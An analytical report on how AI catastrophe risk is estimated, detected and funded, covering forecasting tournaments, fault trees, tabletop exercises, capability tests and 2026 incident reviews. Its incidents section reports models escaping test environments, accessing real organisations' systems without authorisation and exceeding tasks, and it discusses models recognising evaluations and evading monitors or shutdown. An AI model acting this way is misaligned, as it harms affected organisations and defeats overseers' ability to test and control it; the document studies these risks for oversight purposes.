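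In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them discuss it. The worried group ended with a 20% estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. Answering even the most useful question they expected to be resolved by 2030 would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point. However, both groups gave about a 90% chance that very capable AI would exist by 2100. For a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come, which matters a great deal to a budget for the next ten years.

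The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which at its launch had over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about how fast AI advances before 2030. In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work.

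| Group asked | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, no single date | 5% or 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts on the panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

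These rows measure different things. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity need not be existential, so the panel's 10% doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022. The fivefold gap between slow and rapid progress is the most useful result, because people can observe how fast AI advances. For 2030, the experts' figure rises from 0.08% to 1%.

Careful panels still make mistakes. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discovered that the panel's first report had misinterpreted one question. The question asked members to predict how other members would later judge events, but the report treated the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute corrected the error.

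The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%, to the progress that occurred on four tests. For an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

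The evidence doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction too. Across all the settled questions, including ones on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. People who forecast well in the short run were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The results do weaken any low estimate of the risk that depended on AI advancing slowly. A superforecaster who in 2022 thought the risk was small because powerful AI was far away should have raised that estimate by now.

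### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known example in 2021. It covers one route, in which AI systems seek power and people lose control of them by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically: 65%.
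2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40%.
4. Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.

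A chain lets people see where they disagree, but small errors in its steps multiply. If every step is a tenth less likely than Carlsmith thought, the total is 2.7%. People who are reluctant to give very high probabilities will also get too low a total when they split the story into many steps. A chain for one route to catastrophe leaves out other routes, such as engineered germs or a gradual loss of influence.

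In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates accounts for uncertainty about each step, which can span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" and prefers to show the whole spread of results. He thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Suppose, for example, that catastrophe requires three steps, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average probability for each step is 50%, so the average risk of catastrophe is 12.5%. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one gives a risk of 73%, three give 8%, three give 0.9% and one gives 0.1%. The risk is therefore below 1% in half the combinations, and most of the average comes from the one in which all three probabilities are 90%.

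A society that has to decide at once and cares about expected losses should still use 12.5%. Bates's point matters more if the society can wait, because research on a single step could change the decision. Finding out that one step has the low probability would cut the average risk to 2.5%.

### How the average changes the answer

The same problem arises when the numbers come from different people. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. There are three common ways to combine them:

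- The mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) / 10 = 2.1%.
- The median, the middle answer, is 0.1%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 0.17%. To get it, convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert back.

In Jones's model of AI safety spending, the best budget is zero at either of the lower figures and more than 20% of GDP a year for a decade at 2.1%. The model's budgets are probably too high, for the reasons already given, but any model with a cut-off between 0.17% and 2.1% would also recommend spending nothing at the lower figures and something at 2.1%. People who agree on every fact about the survey could therefore still disagree about whether to spend anything.

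The best average depends on why the experts differ. If one of them has the right theory and nobody knows which, there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 20%, and the mean is correct. If they all have much the same theory and their guesses are too high or too low by random factors, the geometric mean makes more sense. The median protects against an expert who answers carelessly or exaggerates to get attention, but it would stay at 0.1% even if the tenth expert had proof. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued over this, and one who favoured the geometric mean of odds as a default accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

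For extinction from AI, the experts seem to differ mainly in their theories. Their estimates did not converge after months of argument over the same evidence, which random error does not easily explain. That favours combining the estimates with something closer to the mean, giving less weight to people who can't give reasons. But a single high estimate can greatly change the mean. If the tenth expert had said 40%, the mean would have been 4.1%, so whoever chooses the panel has a lot of influence over the budget.

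Beard and colleagues point out that medians also cause problems when a risk is estimated by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone. One says 10% and 90%, another 50% and 50%, and the third 90% and 10%. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives overall risks of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. But multiplying the median answers to the two questions, both 50%, gives 25%.

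### Whether policy should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all these figures. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past cases, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past. Another is to derive it from a reliable theory, and there isn't one. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

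A forecaster's good record on elections or wars can't show whether their 1% estimate for an AI catastrophe should really be one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better, and under another, around a trillion.

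This is a strong argument against treating 1% as a measurement, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in a million. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that acting on the lower number requires a very reliable argument for it, which nobody has produced.

Narayanan and Kapoor get round this by putting the burden of proof on governments that restrict people's freedom. Such a government, they say, must justify itself to those people, and a controversial guess is not enough. They therefore set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. The principle is attractive for a ban on publishing AI models but less persuasive for a research grant, which restricts nobody and costs each taxpayer very little. Narayanan and Kapoor do support policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. As one reader of the essay replied, it would be just as sensible to ask that policies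 also help if the risk is high.

Price's more basic reply is that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Risk managers constantly work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice and they have to compare it with the others. A government that refused to put a probability on AI catastrophe would still set a budget, and the budget would imply one. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, adds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others hold people accountable for them. That works for forecasts about AI progress, as the 2022 tournament shows, but much less well for forecasts about extinction.

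Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that superforecasters' estimates deserved the most weight, if any did, because trained forecasters had outdone experts in the past. But the tournament's results have since shown no such advantage overall, and superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI.

Beard and colleagues are also critical, but they want better numbers rather than none, because someone has to set priorities. They rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and every method scored low on at least one. Ordinary surveys scored medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Even a simple model based on historical data can give badly wrong estimates. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

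They recommended structured methods, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and then revise. The 2022 tournament was a large exercise of this kind, and at the end the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of eight. It also produced a detailed record of people's reasons, which an ordinary survey doesn't. Seth Baum, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, notes that the methods that did best in the review are also the hardest to use.

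### Decisions that survive a tenfold error

Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives turning off the lights on leaving a room as a choice that needs no risk estimate. Dividing scarce money does usually need one, but a rough figure may be enough. The way to find out is to work out how high the risk must be for a programme to be worth its cost:

break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

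If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3,400 trillion at Jones's value of $10 million per life. The table applies the formula to three invented programmes.

| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk | If the risk is 3% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.003% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $100 billion | 10% | 0.03% | Buy | Buy | About even |
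| $3 trillion | 10% | 0.9% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The tournament's experts, whose estimate is 3%, would fund all three programmes. If that estimate is ten times too high, only the $3 trillion programme is a mistake. The superforecasters, whose estimate is 0.38%, would fund the first two, and their estimate would have to be more than a hundred times too high for the $1 billion programme not to be worth funding. The two groups can therefore agree on a budget in the billions, and probably in the tens of billions, without settling their dispute. They can't agree on the $3 trillion programme, which would cost the United States about 1% of GDP a year for a decade. They can't agree on delaying AI either, because the lost benefits could also run into trillions.

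These results depend just as heavily on the share of the risk removed. If the $1 billion programme removed only a hundredth as much of the risk, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were at least 0.3%.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found a similar pattern when studying whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered germs. If the end of civilisation is left out, the benefits outweigh the dangers as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality. Both groups in the tournament forecast much less than this, even though the experts' forecasts were 20 times the superforecasters'. Once extinction is included, the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of 140, and the conclusion can change. In one version of the model, it is better to stop speeding science up if the experts' forecasts are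 used and the future is worth more than about 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth enormously more to reach the same conclusion.

### What would make the estimates better

Thresholds are most useful if people set them before they see the estimate. Kent wanted physicists and the public to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposed an experiment, so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit the answer. A doctoral researcher whose comments appear in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests the same order for AI, first finding the probability at which a particular decision would change and then asking whether the evidence puts the risk above or below it. That question is easier to answer than exactly how large the risk is.

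Ord and colleagues suggest testing a method on smaller and more common disasters. The 2026 panel's forecasts allow such a test. Its experts gave a 62% chance, and its superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, both groups expect an even chance of it coming by 2035. One event would be weak evidence, but comparing forecasts of dozens of lesser accidents, sorted by cause, with what happened would show within a few years whether a forecaster understood how AI goes wrong. More of the 2022 tournament's questions can also be scored in 2030.

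Some improvements are easy to make. Researchers can ask survey respondents for both percentages and odds, and publish the full range of answers along with the average. Beard and colleagues recommend following the UN's climate panel, which reports how likely something is separately from its confidence in that estimate. Under that system, "3%, with very low confidence" would be an honest summary of what AI experts believe. Forecasters should also say what they assume people will do in the meantime, since a 3% risk despite heavy spending on safety is very different from a 3% risk without it.

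Other improvements are harder to make. *Probing the Improbable* recommends having independent teams work with different models, and having a "red" team try to show there is a danger while a "blue" team attempts a neutral assessment. Kent would add experts with no stake in the outcome. This is difficult for AI, as it would have been for a judge with the colliders, because many of the people who know the most advanced systems best work for the companies that sell them. Outsiders can check their figures only if the companies let them test the systems.

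## Tools for finding AI dangers and whether they work in time

Researchers look for AI dangers by testing systems, scanning for early signs of trouble, questioning experts, mapping the ways a catastrophe could happen, rehearsing crises and studying accidents. A budget for identification pays for some mix of these tools, and it lowers the risk only if they reveal a danger while people can still act on it.

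### Early signs and expert judgement

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for dangers that nobody is tracking yet. It draws on scattered and often thin evidence, such as new research papers, company announcements and tips from specialists. In one common version, each member of a panel proposes several issues, and everyone scores them for novelty and importance. The panel then discusses the highest-scoring issues and scores them again. The result is a short list of issues to watch, usually without probabilities.

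The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, looked ahead in a similar way in May 2026. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to work out how people might lose the ability to check what AI systems are doing. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) compared this warning with AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, as the experts had warned, and some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

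The rules a scan uses to select risks can exclude the wrong ones. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that seem likely to happen less than once in 100,000 years. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* objects that advanced AI poses exactly these kinds of risk. Even a danger at the top of the list can arrive in an unexpected form. Pandemic influenza ranked first on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

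Once a danger is on the list, structured expert elicitation can help to estimate its size. One well-known method is the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies a precisely worded question and privately gives a lowest plausible answer, a highest plausible answer and a best guess.
2. The experts see everyone's answers without names attached and discuss the reasons for them.
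3. Each expert privately gives a new set of answers.
4. The organisers combine the new answers, usually by averaging them. They may give more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

Suppose four experts put the chance that AI will help with a certain kind of attack at 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%, an average of about 21%. When they discuss their answers, they learn that the fourth expert was counting attacks that would have succeeded without AI. All four then answer the same question. They still disagree, with estimates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, but the average falls to 12.5%.

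Expert elicitation can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and months of argument did little to bring the two sides together in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 specialists, who noted how few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers therefore ask language models to play the experts. This is cheap, and some of the answers have closely tracked those of real experts. But it relies on AI to judge how dangerous AI is, and a more capable model might have reason to distort its answers.

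### Fault trees and linked models

Barrett's method for dividing money starts with a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and its possible causes underneath. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If engineers can put a probability on each basic event, they can use the tree to calculate the probability of the disaster and see which safeguards matter most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example, a study of reactor safety, in 1975.

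Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for one route to disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Six things all have to be true:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
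- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Preventing any one of these would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree shows where people could intervene. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought most of them were too uncertain. They were also unsure of the logic in places, where they marked the gates "AND/OR?".

In a fault tree, the choice between an OR gate and an AND gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on the AI's growth or the measures for holding a superintelligence fail, but they then say that both must fail. If the two failures are independent and have probabilities of 50% and 20%, containment fails 60% of the time with an OR gate and 10% of the time with an AND gate.

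A small tree with invented numbers shows the whole calculation. The disaster at the top is an AI system seriously damaging a company's network.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The system has harmful aims (2%) OR an outsider misuses it (3%) | 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 | 4.9% |
| The monitor misses the attempt (20%) AND the emergency shutdown fails (10%) | 0.2 × 0.1 | 2% |
| Somebody or something makes an attempt AND the safeguards fail | 0.049 × 0.02 | 0.1% |

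Halving the monitor's failure rate would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%. Halving the chance of harmful aims would cut the risk only to 0.08%, because misuse would remain. If both cost the same, the company should improve the monitor first.

That advice depends on two assumptions. The first is that the safeguards fail independently, but an AI clever enough to evade the monitor might also be good at preventing a shutdown. If the shutdown fails in half the cases that the monitor misses, the total risk is 0.5%, five times the original figure. The second is that the tree includes every cause. Another source of attempts with a 5% probability would roughly double the original risk.

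Jackson and colleagues find two problems in current models of AI risk. Most assume that their uncertain quantities are independent, although a system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Accounting for these connections is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with 5 quantities to 45 with 10. Each model also covers only some routes to harm, so workshop participants thought many of the results were best read as lower limits.

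The newer models start with data on past attacks instead of a diagram drawn from scratch. In a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025, researchers choose a typical attack and use past data to estimate how often it happens without AI and how much damage it does. Experts then judge how a model's test scores would change each estimate, and a computer simulates many combinations of the estimates to give a range for the yearly damage. A companion study applied this method to cyberattacks.

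Suppose 100 attackers each try five times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 50%, the expected damage rises to about $51 million. No single change looks alarming, and a test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several of these models on different assumptions, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. If the models' estimates of total damage differ but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in every model, that may be enough reason to fund it.

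### Rehearsing a crisis

Some gaps show up only when people try to use a plan. In a tabletop exercise, organisers give people with relevant experience a scenario and watch them decide what to do. The exercise produces a list of the information, powers and equipment the participants wanted but didn't have.

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who often act as the US president's senior security advisers in a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. After a first discussion, they learn that events have moved on, usually for the worse, and must advise the president again. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports on its page that it has run hundreds of simulations.

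*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

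The players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation with China if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly do both at once, so the players asked for a much faster way to trace AI attacks. They also wanted backup communications, a response plan written in advance and a way to shut down selected machines. Some steps, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, seemed right whoever was to blame.

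In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI and an American company says it has already succeeded. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice in this scenario depended on how much time they thought they had. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that players in a biological scenario wanted better disease surveillance and early warning.

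These findings are useful and took only a few afternoons to produce, but they concern how people might respond to a danger. They are not evidence that a rogue AI is likely, because the organisers wrote one into the story. The players may also be atypical, since analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs and current or former government officials filled the other 17.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

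To test a model's capabilities, testers give it a set of tasks and perhaps some tools, such as a web browser. They may switch off the model's safeguards to see what it could do without them. They run the tasks repeatedly and compare the success rate with that of earlier models or human experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 systems, which were beginning to rival human experts in several fields.

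A high benchmark score shows that a model has a skill, but a catastrophe also requires someone to use the skill, a target and defences that fail. About 80 people from government, industry and universities discussed this problem at a meeting in Washington in September 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records their view that existing benchmarks measure strategic risk poorly. They preferred to watch for abilities with obvious consequences, such as automating much of research or working alone for long periods.

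Trials with people come closer to measuring real danger than written tests of biological knowledge do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied 153 novices in a laboratory, some of whom had help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is evidence against the fear that the models of mid-2025 had made dangerous laboratory work easy. In 2025, several companies had been unable to rule out that their own new models could help novices with such work.

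The trial could have missed a smaller effect. Suppose it had two groups of about 76 people, and 5% of the unaided group would succeed. If AI doubled that to 10%, there would be only about four more successes, and the difference would be statistically significant in roughly one in five trials of that size. The result is also weak evidence about people with some training, or about newer models. The trial took place in 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so by the end of 2026 the models it used were more than a year old.

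Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model does something harmful in 1 run out of 500, a test of 43 runs has a 92% chance of missing it.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Incident reporting begins after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Companies and users report what happened, investigators look for causes, and other organisations get a warning. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. Voluntary records are less complete. For example, databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped someone find or exploit a flaw.

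This tool had an unusually good test in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online.

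Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case that the search missed. Staff discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. It had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

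The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, and few industries could examine so much of their own past so quickly. But Claude comes from the same family as the models under review, so it may share their blind spots.

AISI had an incident of its own while testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was normal practice at the time, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

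These cases show capable models carrying a task into the real world without authorisation, which is evidence about loss of control that no questionnaire or diagram could have provided. They also show that looking for danger can create it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months because the testing itself was unsafe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that most testing could resume only around the start of October. By then, staff had restricted internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran.

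### When the model suspects a test

Behavioural tests work best when a model behaves as it would outside the test, but many recent models notice that they may be in one. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

When a model notices a test, its good results become hard to interpret, even though noticing doesn't prove that it acts differently. The argument over AISI's incident shows this problem. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 when researchers tried similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of the test. The better scores mean the danger has fallen if the reason is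 training, but not if it is awareness.

If dangerous models recognise a safety test and behave well during it, a pass can be much weaker evidence of safety, and testers may not know this is happening. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and safe models always pass. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If most dangerous models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of all dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

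### Outside reviews of a company's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists models' awareness of tests among its limitations. It also lists the possibilities that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, and that some misbehaviour might occur only in particular settings. The report still rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

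METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked Anthropic's reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Finding no danger is reassuring only if someone has checked that the methods would detect it, and the review suggests they may miss it just as models become capable enough to be dangerous.

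METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. By August the evidence had become weaker in one respect. According to a commentator's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), models had saturated the best task-based tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer show how much further it had grown. The post also notes that a gap in one of the company's chemical and biological safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

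In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The models dated from July 15, almost four months earlier. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to respond, but much of that time can pass before outsiders can tell whether a model has crossed it.

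METR saw a great deal of private information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published version, saying that it could help other AI developers. The assessors also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. More access would therefore help the public judge the dispute but might not settle it.

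Testing before release may also start too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, when a company is already using a model internally. Tests run just before release would miss that period.

### Why asteroids were easier

The search for large asteroids shows what identification can achieve in good conditions. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and by about 2011 it had done so. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The search alone largely settled whether a large impact was coming soon, for a small fraction of the cost of a defence against every imaginable asteroid.

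GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* calls asteroids arguably the best-understood global catastrophic risk, but says researchers know much less about how people would fare after a large impact. The search for dangerous asteroids worked because orbits are predictable. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can rule it out as a threat, and new large asteroids rarely appear.

New AI dangers keep appearing, because companies keep building new systems and people keep finding new uses for them. Suppose n new dangers appear every six months, and by the end of each six months researchers have found a share f of all those still unknown. The number that remain unknown settles at

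n × (1 − f) / f

If ten new dangers appear in each round and researchers find half of all those still unknown, the number left unknown settles at ten. If they find 80%, it settles at 2.5. Almost no new dangerous asteroids appear, so the number left unknown falls towards zero and the search can more or less end. If the search for AI dangers stopped, the number would climb again. If AI development went twice as fast, researchers would have to find a larger share in each round to keep the number from rising.

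The danger from AI also changes in response to efforts to find it. A model may act differently in a test, developers train new models partly to do well on old tests, and criminals change their methods when a company blocks them. Because asteroids don't react to being observed, identifying AI dangers is more like disease surveillance than an asteroid survey, and a society that funds this work should expect to keep funding it.

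### What the tools find and what they miss

Each tool is better at some dangers than others.

| Tool | What it finds best | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | New problems that a few specialists have noticed | Dangers that seem too remote or unlikely to list |
| Expert elicitation | How large known dangers seem to informed people, and why they disagree | Anything the experts haven't thought of |
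| Fault trees and risk models | Weak points on a known route to harm | Missing routes, and safeguards that fail together |
| Tabletop exercises | Missing plans, powers and equipment | Dangers that the organisers didn't imagine |
| Capability tests | Specific skills, such as hacking | Rare or hidden behaviour, and conduct that changes outside the test |
| Incident reports | Faults that have already caused trouble | Disasters that come without smaller accidents first |

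Misuse is easier to investigate than other routes to catastrophe. An attacker needs particular skills and materials, so researchers can test each skill, compare how people perform with and without AI, and study how past attacks succeeded or failed.

The tools cover loss of control less well. Tests can show whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape human control, and the incidents of 2026 gave some evidence of how models behave when they have a real opportunity. It is much harder to establish whether a model would try to escape in a situation it believed to be real. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods for detecting loss of control have not kept up with what AI can do, although companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents.

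All six tools might fail to detect a gradual loss of human influence. Every model could pass its tests and every company could report its accidents while institutions slowly stopped depending on people. Statistics on employment, wages and political power would be more likely to reveal this loss. But distinguishing a lasting decline from an ordinary recession could take years of data, and by then the people who wanted to reverse the decline might have less power to do so.

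## What is spent on AI safety and whether it lowers the risk

Spending on AI safety grew very quickly in 2026, but it is still far below the optimal level in Jones's model, which is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Nobody knows the exact total because donors, governments and companies count different things, and companies publish very little about what they spend.

### What donors give

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in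 all of 2025. These figures count grants when they are promised, and some of the grants will take years to spend.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who give or seek grants, lists 11 charitable funders. Its figures, many of them guesses, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. For example, the bulletin doubles the amount for the first half of 2026 to get $350 million for the year for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors. The totals may also count some money twice, because some funders give to others on the list. Even so, donors now seem to be giving more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley's argument strongly supports.

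The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI, could become a much larger donor. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But it gave away only about $41 million that year, and the bulletin counts none of that as AI safety spending.

The foundation now has a programme for "AI resilience", run by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so a study of how chatbots affect teenagers would count towards the total despite having little to do with existential risk. In December, the Chinese technology site TMTPost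 reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Both figures cover all its causes. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and curing disease in the years ahead, but Zaremba doesn't say how much will go to each.

More money may come if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that the planned sales would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of their assets each year, they would give roughly $40 billion annually across all causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year and roughly double what donors now give to AI safety.

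Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much investors thought those companies were worth. If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, there might be less danger. But if they fell after a serious accident, donors would have less to give just when safety work looked most urgent.

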